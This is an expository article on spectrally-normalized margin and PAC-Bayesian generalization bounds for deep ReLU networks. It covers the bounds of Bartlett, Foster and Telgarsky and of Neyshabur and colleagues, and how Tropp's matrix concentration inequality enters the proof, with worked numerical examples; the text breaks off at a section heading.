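# Spectral-norm concentration and generalization bounds for deep and wide neural networks

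## What does a norm-based generalization bound promise?

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained predictor's error rate on new data, using only quantities computed from the training data and the predictor. Older bounds for neural networks depend on the number of weights, while norm-based bounds depend on how large the weights are, as measured by norms of the weight matrices. Researchers have worked on norm-based bounds since the 1990s, but they have not settled how far these bounds explain generalization in the networks people use. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, list results on both sides and write that the matter "remains unclear after much investigation".

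### Networks, errors and margins

A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step in between. With weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ it computes

$$f_w(x)=W_d\,\phi(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights together and $\phi$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative entry of a vector by zero. The depth $d$ is the number of layers and the width $h$ is the number of units in each, so the network has roughly $dh^2$ weights. The output is a list of scores, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to fit $m$ labelled examples. Assume throughout that every input vector has length at most $B$.

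The theory also assumes that the training examples and all later examples come independently from one unknown distribution, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, and the generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. A small gap does not guarantee a good predictor, since a network whose training error and true error are both 90% has a gap of zero.

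Norm-based bounds use a stricter count of training mistakes. The margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. If an image of a cat scores 3.0 for "cat" and 2.2 for "dog", its highest-scoring wrong class, its margin is 0.8. The margin loss $L_\gamma(f_w)$ is the probability that a fresh example has margin at most $\gamma$, and $\hat L_\gamma(f_w)$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. The cat image counts as correct at $\gamma=0.5$ and as a mistake at $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0$ the margin loss is the ordinary error, with ties counted as errors.

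### Why counting weights fails

Suppose someone chooses a predictor before seeing any data. Its training error is an average of $m$ independent outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds the training error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$ and $m=50{,}000$, the size of the usual training set for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), this bound is less than 0.7 percentage points.

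A trained network is different because training selects it for its fit to these same examples. The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which requires training and true error to be close for every predictor in a class at once. Alquier (2021) shows in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that, for a class of $M$ predictors, adding up the $M$ small probabilities of failure increases the allowance to $\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)/2m}$. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, $\ln M$ is about 36.6 million, and the formula limits the gap to about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but carries no information.

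A more refined count, the VC dimension, does not give a useful bound either. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), for ReLU networks it is the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. That is about $d^2h^2$, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, write the resulting limit on the gap as $\sqrt{d^2h^2/m}$, ignoring logarithms. For three layers of 512 units and 50,000 examples, this limit is about 7. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, recall that for the worst distribution the differences between training and true error do grow at this rate, so any improvement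 has to use something about the particular weights or data.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, then trained it again with every label replaced by a random one. Without data augmentation or weight decay, it reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. The architecture and the number of examples were the same in both runs, so a bound computed from those two things alone must allow for a gap of about 0.9 between training and test accuracy, even for the true-label run, where the gap was about 0.14.

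An earlier experiment had already cast doubt on size as the right measure. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero, but test error kept falling as they added more. They drew an analogy with matrix factorization, where limiting the norm of the two factors often controls generalization better than limiting their inner dimension, and conjectured that training implicitly favours networks of low norm.

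### What linear classifiers suggested

For linear classifiers, theorists already had a bound with no parameter count in it. The derivation is short. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its members can match pure noise: assign random signs $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ to the training inputs, find the predictor whose outputs correlate best with them, and average that correlation over the random signs. For unrestricted neural networks, which can fit random labels, Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1, the useless maximum. For linear predictors $x\mapsto\langle v,x\rangle$ with $\lVert v\rVert\le A$, the best correlation is

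$$\frac{A}{m}\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^m\varepsilon_i x_i\Big\rVert .$$

The random signs largely cancel, so the expected length of this sum is at most $B\sqrt m$, and the complexity is at most $AB/\sqrt m$. This bound does not depend on the number of coordinates of $x$, so a classifier with a million features gets the same guarantee as one with ten if $A$, $B$ and $m$ are the same.

A norm means little without a margin, because doubling $v$ doubles every margin and changes no prediction. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the ratio of complexity to margin is what matters. Here that ratio is $A/\gamma$, which gives a limit on the gap of order $AB/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. Researchers hoped that a network with millions of weights might also have a small ratio of norm to margin, if they could find the right norm.

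### Measuring a matrix

A matrix has several norms, and they can differ a great deal. The spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value, the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F$ treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and takes its length. The (2,1) norm of a matrix adds up the lengths of its columns. The bound below applies it to the transpose, $\lVert W^\top\rVert_{2,1}$, and so adds up the lengths of the rows of $W$, each of which holds the incoming weights of one unit. The stable rank, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/\lVert W\rVert_2^2$, lies between 1 and the rank, and it is small when one direction dominates. Take

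$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | square root of the larger eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, which is 45 | 6.71 |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{9+0+16+25}$ | 7.07 |
| (2,1) norm of the transpose | row lengths $3+\sqrt{41}$ | 9.40 |
| Stable rank | $50/45$ | 1.11 |

$W$ stretches $(1,1)$ the most, sending it to $(3,9)$, a factor of 6.71. It stretches $(1,-1)$ by a factor of only 2.24. $W$ has rank 2, but because it stretches one direction much more than the other, its stable rank is close to 1.

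The spectral norm is the natural one for following a signal through a network. Let two vectors $u$ and $v$ enter a layer. The ReLU never increases the distance between them, since $|\max(0,a)-\max(0,b)|\le|a-b|$ for each coordinate, and multiplication by $W_i$ increases it by a factor of at most $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$. Applying this layer by layer gives

$$\lVert f_w(x)-f_w(x')\rVert\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2\Big)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

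The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number that could replace the product. This bound is sometimes loose. If $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate and deletes the second, while $W_2$ deletes the first and doubles the second, the product is 4, but the network outputs zero for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.

The spectral norm of a matrix with a single row is the length of that row, so a one-layer network with one output reduces to the linear case. The product of spectral norms divided by $\gamma$ therefore naturally generalizes $A/\gamma$. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both the product and all the margins by ten, so the ratio stays the same if $\gamma$ is scaled with the margins.

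### The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this form. For ReLU networks with inputs of length at most $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every margin $\gamma>0$ and every choice of weights satisfy

$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R_w\ln h}{\gamma\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right),$$

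$$R_w=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\lVert W_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and $h$ is here the largest dimension of any layer, input and output included.

The left side is the true error, and the first term on the right is the training margin loss. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the second term but makes more training examples count as mistakes. Because the theorem holds for all margins at once, one may choose $\gamma$ after training. The factor $B/\gamma$ compares the size of the inputs with the size of the margins. The last term accounts for the confidence level and is usually tiny.

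The paper calls the remaining quantity, $R_w$, the spectral complexity. It is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction, which sums over the layers how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix $M_i$, relative to the layer's spectral norm. The reference matrices must be fixed before seeing the data. The simplest choice is zero. For a residual network, whose layers make adjustments to their input, Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity matrix, so that a layer adds little to the sum if training leaves it close to the identity.

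If two layers both equal the example matrix and $M_i=0$, the product of their spectral norms is 45 and the correction is about 4.0, so $R_w$ is about 178. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is then below 1 only if $\gamma\sqrt m$ exceeds $178B$.

Bartlett and colleagues correctly stress that depth and width appear explicitly only in logarithms, but the bound can still grow faster with both through the norms. If all $d$ layers have the same ratio $a=\lVert W^\top\rVert_{2,1}/\lVert W\rVert_2$, the correction equals $d^{3/2}a$. The ratio $a$ can be anything from 1 to $h$. An $h\times h$ identity matrix has $a=h$, because each of its $h$ rows has length 1 and its spectral norm is also 1. In general, $a$ is at most $\sqrt{hr}$, where $r$ is the stable rank. The bound is free of a parameter count in the sense that it need not grow with width, beyond the logarithm, when the weights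 are suitably concentrated. Whether training produces such weights is an empirical question.

The proof uses covering numbers. A cover of a set is a finite list of points such that every member of the set lies within some distance $\epsilon$ of a point on the list. Covers let us treat an infinite class almost as if it were finite.

1. For each layer, Maurey's sparsification lemma provides a finite list of matrices that approximates every allowed $W_i$ in its effect on the data. The logarithm of the list's length grows with the square of the (2,1) norm and with $1/\epsilon_i^2$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the error allowed at that layer.
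2. An induction carries the errors forward. An error on entering layer $i$ grows by at most $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$, and the layer adds its own $\epsilon_i$. This is where the product of spectral norms comes from.
3. A cover of the whole network combines one choice from each list, so the logarithms add. Dividing a fixed total error among the layers in the cheapest way produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2.
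4. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool, converts the covers at all scales into a limit on Rademacher complexity. A loss function that falls from 1 to 0 over a margin of width $\gamma$ contributes the factor $1/\gamma$.

The product of spectral norms in this theorem comes from the layer-by-layer induction alone. The proof never adds noise to the weights or estimates the spectral norm of a random matrix, so a sharper matrix concentration inequality would not change the theorem. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks with a given limit on the product of spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that limit. They have no matching lower bound for the correction factor.

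### The PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes bounds also use concentration inequalities, but their guarantee is for a random predictor. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". We choose a probability distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data, and a second distribution $Q$, called the posterior, after training. The names are a little misleading, since $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as "an analytical device", which the learning algorithm may never use.

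The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} .$$

It is zero when $Q=P$, positive otherwise, and infinite if $Q$ puts probability somewhere that $P$ rules out. In words, the theorem states that a network drawn at random from $Q$ has, on average, a true error close to its average training error, provided $Q$ has not moved far from $P$ relative to the number of examples. In the version that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro use, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, all posteriors $Q$ satisfy

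$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[L_0(f_w)]\le\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\hat L_0(f_w)]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)}{m-1}} .$$

Alquier presents the KL term as the replacement for the $\ln M$ of the finite case. If $P$ is uniform over $M$ predictors and $Q$ puts all its mass on one of them, the divergence equals $\ln M$. His proof of a closely related bound starts from Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor, averages it over the prior, and then switches from $P$ to $Q$, which introduces the term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$. Because $P$ does not depend on the data, the averaging is valid and no union bound over predictors is needed.

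With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the square-root term stays below 1 only if the divergence is below about 6,200. The count of 32-bit networks came to 36.6 million, so the posterior has to be far cheaper to specify than a full list of weights. Gaussian noise makes this possible. Let $P$ be a normal distribution centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, and let $Q$ be the same distribution centred at the trained weights, so that a draw from $Q$ is the trained network plus a random perturbation $U_i$ of each $W_i$. Then

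$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2 ,$$

and the number of weights has dropped out of the formula. Without any noise, $Q$ would sit on a single point and the divergence would be infinite. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter, so the proof wants as much noise as possible. But the guarantee then covers the noisy network, and it carries over to the trained one only if the noise leaves the class scores nearly unchanged. How large $\sigma$ can be before the scores move too far depends on how much the random matrices $U_i$ can stretch a vector, which is their spectral norm.

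## Where does a matrix concentration inequality enter the proof?

A matrix concentration inequality bounds the probability that a random matrix's spectral norm exceeds a given value. The PAC-Bayesian proof of Neyshabur and colleagues uses such an inequality once, to determine how large the noise level $\sigma$ can be.

In their theorem, $r_i$ is the stable rank of layer $i$. For any margin $\gamma$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, all weights satisfy

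$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\,\sum_{i=1}^d r_i+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

Unlike the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, this one requires $\gamma$ to be chosen before training. Choosing it afterwards requires proving the bound for each margin in a list, which adds another logarithmic term.

### From the noisy network to the trained one

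A margin lemma carries the PAC-Bayes guarantee over to the network without noise. Let $u$ stand for the noise in all layers together. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2 over the noise, every class score moves by less than $\gamma/4$ on every input of length at most $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\Vert\,P)+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}}{m-1}} .$$

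Neither error term still contains noise. The *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that PAC-Bayes is only a tool for deriving the bound here, and that the weights in the final guarantee are not random.

To prove the lemma, we discard all noise that moves at least one score by $\gamma/4$ or more, and draw noisy weights $\tilde w$ from what remains. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it moves by less than $\gamma/2$. For example, the cat image from before has scores of 3.0 for "cat" and 2.2 for the runner-up, so its margin is 0.8. If $\gamma=0.5$, each score moves by less than 0.125, and the margin stays between 0.55 and 1.05.

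Now suppose the trained network gets an example wrong. Its margin there is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is at most $\gamma/2$. In the same way, if the noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the trained network has a margin of at most $\gamma$ on it. The PAC-Bayes theorem, applied at margin $\gamma/2$, joins these two facts:

$$L_0(f_w)\le\mathbb E\,L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})\le\mathbb E\,\hat L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})+\text{KL term}\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\text{KL term}.$$

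Discarding noise changes the posterior and therefore changes the divergence. Because at least half of the probability remains, the new divergence is at most $2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$, where KL is the old one. This doubling contributes to the constant 4 in the lemma. Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, start from a tighter form of the PAC-Bayes theorem and obtain a constant of 1 instead of 4.

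The lemma's condition must hold for every vector of length at most $B$, including vectors that resemble no training image, so the proof needs a worst-case limit on how much the scores can change.

### How noise spreads through the layers

That limit is the perturbation lemma, which Neyshabur and colleagues call the main ingredient of their proof. If $\lVert U_i\rVert_2\le\lVert W_i\rVert_2/d$ in every layer, then for every input of length at most $B$

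$$\lVert f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\rVert\le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert_2}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The left side is the length of the whole vector of score changes, so it also limits the change in any single score.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance between the noisy and the clean signal after layer $i$, and let $f_w^i(x)$ be the clean signal. Then

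$$\Delta_{i+1}\le\big(\lVert W_{i+1}\rVert_2+\lVert U_{i+1}\rVert_2\big)\Delta_i+\lVert U_{i+1}\rVert_2\,\lVert f_w^i(x)\rVert .$$

The first term is the accumulated error after it passes through the noisy layer. The second is the new error from the noise matrix acting on the clean signal. The clean signal has norm at most $B$ times the product of the spectral norms so far. In the bound, each layer's new error is therefore multiplied by the norms of the layers before and after it, but not by its own. This is why the lemma has the full product, with $\lVert U_i\rVert_2/\lVert W_i\rVert_2$ inside the sum.

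The condition on $U_i$ keeps the effect of the noise from growing exponentially with depth. It limits the extra stretch in each layer to a factor of $1+1/d$, so the total over $d$ layers is at most $(1+1/d)^d$, which is always below $e$. For ten layers, the total is at most $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$. If the noise were as large as the weights, it could reach $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

For ten layers of spectral norm 1, each with noise of norm 0.01, the lemma limits the change in the output to $0.27B$. Applying the recursion directly gives $(1.01^{10}-1)B\approx0.10B$, so the constant $e$ is loose when the noise is small. The product of norms can be much looser, since it treats every layer as stretching the error by the maximum possible amount.

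This lemma is deterministic and holds for any matrices $U_i$ that satisfy the condition. The noise enters it only through the $d$ spectral norms $\lVert U_i\rVert_2$.

### Giving every layer the same norm

The noise has the same $\sigma$ in every layer, but the layers' norms can differ a lot. Noise of norm 0.1 is small relative to a layer of norm 8 but large relative to a layer of norm 0.2.

We can avoid this problem in ReLU networks by rescaling the layers. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so scaling one layer down and another up by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. Let $\beta=(\prod\lVert W_i\rVert_2)^{1/d}$ be the geometric mean of the spectral norms. Multiplying each $W_i$ by $\beta/\lVert W_i\rVert_2$ gives every layer spectral norm $\beta$. For example, if two layers have norms 8 and 2, then $\beta=4$,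 so we halve the first layer and double the second, and the product of the norms stays 16. The stable ranks do not change either, since each is a ratio of two norms of the same matrix.

Every quantity in the theorem is therefore the same for the rescaled network, so the proof can assume that all layers have spectral norm $\beta$. This rescaling works only for some activation functions. Liao and colleagues also treat message-passing graph networks, which cannot be rescaled this way when they use bounded activations such as the sigmoid. For these networks, they had to construct a substitute for $\beta$, and they see no general way to do this for other architectures.

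### How large is the noise?

The concentration inequality comes in here. A single normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. Tropp's *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) extends this to matrices. For an $h\times h$ matrix of independent normal entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, it gives

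$$\Pr\big(\lVert U_i\rVert_2\ge t\big)\le2h\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)} .$$

The exponent contains $h\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ because Tropp's general formula uses the largest total variance in any row or column, and here every row and column has $h$ entries of variance $\sigma^2$.

The factor $2h$ in front is the dimensional factor. Tropp takes the exponential of a random symmetric matrix and bounds its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, by the largest eigenvalue times the number of eigenvalues. A noise matrix is not symmetric, so the argument first places it inside a symmetric matrix of twice the size, which has $2h$ eigenvalues. Tropp shows that the factor is necessary for some random matrices, such as diagonal ones, but leads to an overestimate for dense symmetric Gaussian matrices.

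The factor in front of the exponential matters because the inequality is trivial until the exponential is small enough to bring the right side below 1. With $h=1{,}000$, this happens when $t$ reaches about $123\sigma$.

The margin lemma needs all the layers to behave at once. By a union bound, the probability that at least one of the $d$ noise matrices has a norm above $t$ is at most $2dh\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)}$. Setting this equal to 1/2, the failure rate that the margin lemma allows, and solving for $t$ gives

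$$t=\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)} .$$

This is about $146\sigma$ for ten layers of 1,000 units and about $129\sigma$ for a single layer, so the union bound over layers increases it only slightly.

### Choosing the noise level

Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, all the noise matrices have spectral norm at most $c\sigma$. Tropp's inequality gives this bound with $c=\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$, but the next steps work for any $c$.

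With every layer's norm equal to $\beta$, the perturbation lemma limits the change in the output to $eBd\beta^{d-1}c\sigma$. This has to stay within $\gamma/4$, so the largest noise level the proof allows is

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{4eBd\beta^{d-1}c} .$$

A smaller $\sigma$ would also satisfy the margin lemma but would raise the KL term, as Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, note. Putting this $\sigma$ into the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians gives

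$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2=8e^2\,\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\,d^2c^2\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\,\sum_{i=1}^d r_i .$$

The second equality uses $\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2=\beta^2r_i$, which turns $\beta^{2d-2}$ into $\beta^{2d}$, the squared product of spectral norms.

The concentration inequality affects the result only through $c$, the estimate of the noise norm relative to $\sigma$. Doubling $c$ halves $\sigma$, which quadruples the KL divergence and doubles the complexity term, since that term contains the square root of the divergence. An overestimate of $c$ therefore weakens the theorem but leaves it true. Tropp's inequality gives $c^2=2h\ln(4dh)$, which produces the factor $h\ln(dh)$ in the theorem.

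### A grid over norms

The argument still has a gap. The prior has to be independent of the training data, but it has the same $\sigma$ as the noise, and the formula for $\sigma$ contains $\beta$, which depends on the trained weights.

If the prior depended on the trained weights, we would again be applying a guarantee for a fixed predictor to a trained one. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, points out that even when such a guarantee holds, every dataset could be misleading for the predictor trained on it.

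Neyshabur and colleagues therefore fix a list of values $\tilde\beta$ before seeing any data and prove the bound separately for each. After training, they use a value within $\beta/d$ of the true $\beta$. Then $\tilde\beta^{d-1}$ and $\beta^{d-1}$ differ by a factor of at most $e$, and allowing for this gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,dB\tilde\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}},$$

where 42 is $4\sqrt2\,e^2$ rounded up.

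The list can be short because the theorem is trivial outside a limited range of $\beta$. If $\beta^d<\gamma/2B$, all scores lie within $\gamma/2$ of zero, so no margin exceeds $\gamma$ and the training margin loss is 1. If $\beta^d>\gamma\sqrt m/2B$, the complexity term is above 1. Neyshabur and colleagues cover the range in between with $dm^{1/2d}$ values, which is about 17 for ten layers and 50,000 examples. A more careful count by Liao and colleagues gives 4. Either way, a union bound over the list adds only the logarithm of its length to the numerator.

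The lower end of the range also guarantees the condition of the perturbation lemma. Liao and colleagues show that the chosen $\sigma$ keeps $\lVert U_i\rVert_2$ below $\beta/d$ whenever $\beta^d\ge\gamma/4eB$, an inequality that holds throughout the range.

### A ten-layer example

The table lists each factor in the theorem's main term, the proof step that produces it, and its value for an example network. The network has ten layers of 1,000 units, and every layer has spectral norm 1 and stable rank 100. It is trained on 50,000 examples, with $B/\gamma=1$.

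| Factor | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $B^2/\gamma^2$ | input length in the perturbation lemma, and the allowance of $\gamma/4$ in the margin lemma | 1 |
| $d^2$ | sum of $d$ noise norms in the perturbation lemma, which makes $\sigma$ proportional to $1/d$ | 100 |
| $h$ | row and column variance $h\sigma^2$ in Tropp's inequality | 1,000 |
| $\ln(dh)$ | dimensional factor $2h$, and the union bound over $d$ layers | 9.2 |
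| $\prod\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2$ | worst-case stretching in the perturbation lemma | 1 |
| $\sum r_i$ | Frobenius norms in the KL divergence | 1,000 |

The factors multiply to about 920 million. Dividing by the 50,000 training examples and taking the square root gives a complexity term of about 136. The bound is vacuous even though the product of spectral norms is 1, so the network cannot stretch differences between inputs. Bringing the term down to 1 would take about 920 million training examples.

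This calculation leaves out the constants. With the constants of Neyshabur and colleagues, and with 1 on the list of values for $\tilde\beta$, the noise level is $\sigma\approx0.000023$. A typical weight in this network has size 0.01, so the proof allows noise of about a quarter of one percent of a weight. The KL divergence is then about $9\times10^{11}$, which makes the complexity term in the margin lemma about 17,000 at $\delta=0.01$. For that term to be below 1, the divergence would have to be below about 3,100.

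Larger spectral norms greatly increase the complexity term. If every layer has spectral norm 1.5 and the same stable rank, the product of the norms is $1.5^{10}\approx58$, and the term without constants rises from 136 to about 7,800.

### Comparison with counting parameters

For the same network, the VC-dimension bound, $\sqrt{d^2h^2/m}$, is about 45. This is also vacuous, but it is smaller than the norm-based bound of 136, so counting parameters gives a better bound here.

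Neyshabur and colleagues work out when their bound would win. They take the favourable case in which $B/\gamma$ times the product of norms is about 1, give all layers the same norms and ignore logarithms. The numerator is then $d^3hr$, where $r$ is the stable rank of each layer, and the VC bound has $d^2h^2$. The norm-based bound is therefore smaller when

$$r\ll\frac hd .$$

In the example, $h/d$ and the stable rank are both 100, so the two numerators are equal and the factor $\ln(dh)$ makes the norm-based bound the weaker one. With a stable rank of 10, the complexity term falls to about 43, just below the VC limit.

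Neyshabur and colleagues call the condition fairly mild, since the stable rank cannot exceed $h$ and only matrices that stretch all directions equally reach that value. A layer has a lower stable rank if many of its units are similar, its matrix has low rank, or many rows are close to zero. Random matrices without such structure do not meet the condition. The condition also gets harder to meet with depth. A network with 100 layers and 1,000 units per layer would need stable ranks well below 10.

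Even if it improves on the VC bound, the theorem is vacuous for ten layers, 1,000 units and 50,000 examples, whatever the weights are. With the smallest possible stable rank, which is 1, the example network has a complexity term of 13.6. Reducing the product of norms to $\gamma/2B$ still leaves a term of 6.8, and below that limit no training example has a margin above $\gamma$.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound first contained the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the weight matrices, and the PAC-Bayesian bound was smaller when those matrices were dense. They then replaced the sum with the (2,1) norm. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that, up to logarithmic factors, the revised bound is always at least as good as their PAC-Bayesian bound and matches it when all the units in a layer have incoming weights of the same length. They claim that their own proof is simpler and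 that others can adapt it by changing the prior or the noise.

### The same steps in later papers

Others have adapted this proof many times. Liao and colleagues extended it to graph networks, where each data point is a graph and the perturbation lemma gains a factor that grows with the largest number of neighbours a node has. *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) restates both the original bound and this extension. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which studies image classes with few examples, uses the same rescaling, grid and noise estimate $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$ to bound the error on the worst class.

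Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, apply the proof to language models that grade other models' answers. They train a small network to estimate how likely a grade is to match a human's. Their theorem bounds the probability that the network ranks a pair of grades in the wrong order, and its complexity term contains the same $d^2h\ln(dh)$ factor, product of squared norms and sum of stable ranks.

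They also add an approximation of this term to the training objective as a penalty. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with competing answers, using grades from the model Mistral-7B-instruct, the share of misranked pairs was 38.7% without the penalty, 33.9% with a penalty weight of 0.0001, and 39.4% with a penalty weight of 0.01. So a complexity term may be useful as a penalty even if its bound is vacuous, because training depends only on the term's relative size for different network weights.

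The long-tailed recognition paper and Jin and colleagues both take their tail bound from *The spectral norm of Gaussian matrices with correlated entries* (Bandeira and Boedihardjo, 2021). That paper notes that the logarithm can be removed when the entries are independent and have similar variances. The noise in these proofs meets both conditions, since its entries are independent and have equal variances.

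## How loose is the inequality for wide and for structured layers?

Tropp's inequality applies to every matrix with Gaussian entries, even when the entries depend on one another, but how much it overestimates the norm depends on the layer. In a dense layer, where every pair of input and output units has its own weight, the estimate is two to three times too large at common widths. In a convolutional layer, which reuses a small set of weights, the inequality's logarithmic factor can be correct, but a proof that treats the layer as dense can overestimate the noise by a factor of ten or more.

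### Gaussian matrices as sums

We can write any symmetric $h\times h$ matrix with jointly Gaussian entries of mean zero as

$$X=\sum_i g_iA_i,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal numbers and the $A_i$ are fixed symmetric matrices. Each $A_i$ records where $g_i$ appears in $X$ and with what coefficient. For a diagonal matrix of independent normal numbers, $A_i$ has a 1 in the $i$-th diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. If one random number appears in a thousand places, its $A_i$ has a thousand nonzero entries.

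The scale of $X$ is the quantity $\sigma(X)$, defined by

$$\sigma(X)^2=\Big\lVert\sum_iA_i^2\Big\rVert_2 .$$

$\sigma(X)$ describes the whole matrix, while $\sigma$ alone is the standard deviation of the noise on one weight. For a matrix that is not symmetric, $\sigma(X)^2$ is the larger of $\lVert\sum A_iA_i^\top\rVert_2$ and $\lVert\sum A_i^\top A_i\rVert_2$. A dense noise matrix has $\sigma(X)=\sigma\sqrt h$.

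Lust-Piquard and Pisier's noncommutative Khintchine inequality bounds the expected norm from both sides. Tropp (2015), in *Second-Order Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, states it with explicit constants:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma(X)\;\le\;\mathbb E\lVert X\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{e(1+2\ln h)}\;\sigma(X).$$

For $h=1{,}000$, the lower limit is $0.7\,\sigma(X)$ and the upper limit is $6.3\,\sigma(X)$. Two examples in Tropp's paper show that $\sigma(X)$ alone cannot narrow this range much. A diagonal matrix of independent standard normal numbers has $\sigma(X)=1$ and a norm of about $\sqrt{2\ln h}$, which is about 3.7 for $h=1{,}000$. A symmetric matrix with independent entries of variance $1/h$ also has $\sigma(X)\approx1$, but its norm is about 2 for all large $h$.

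The norm of the diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, and the largest of $h$ normal random variables grows with $h$. Any inequality that uses only $\sigma(X)$ and $h$ has to hold for this matrix, so it must include the logarithm.

### Where the logarithm comes from

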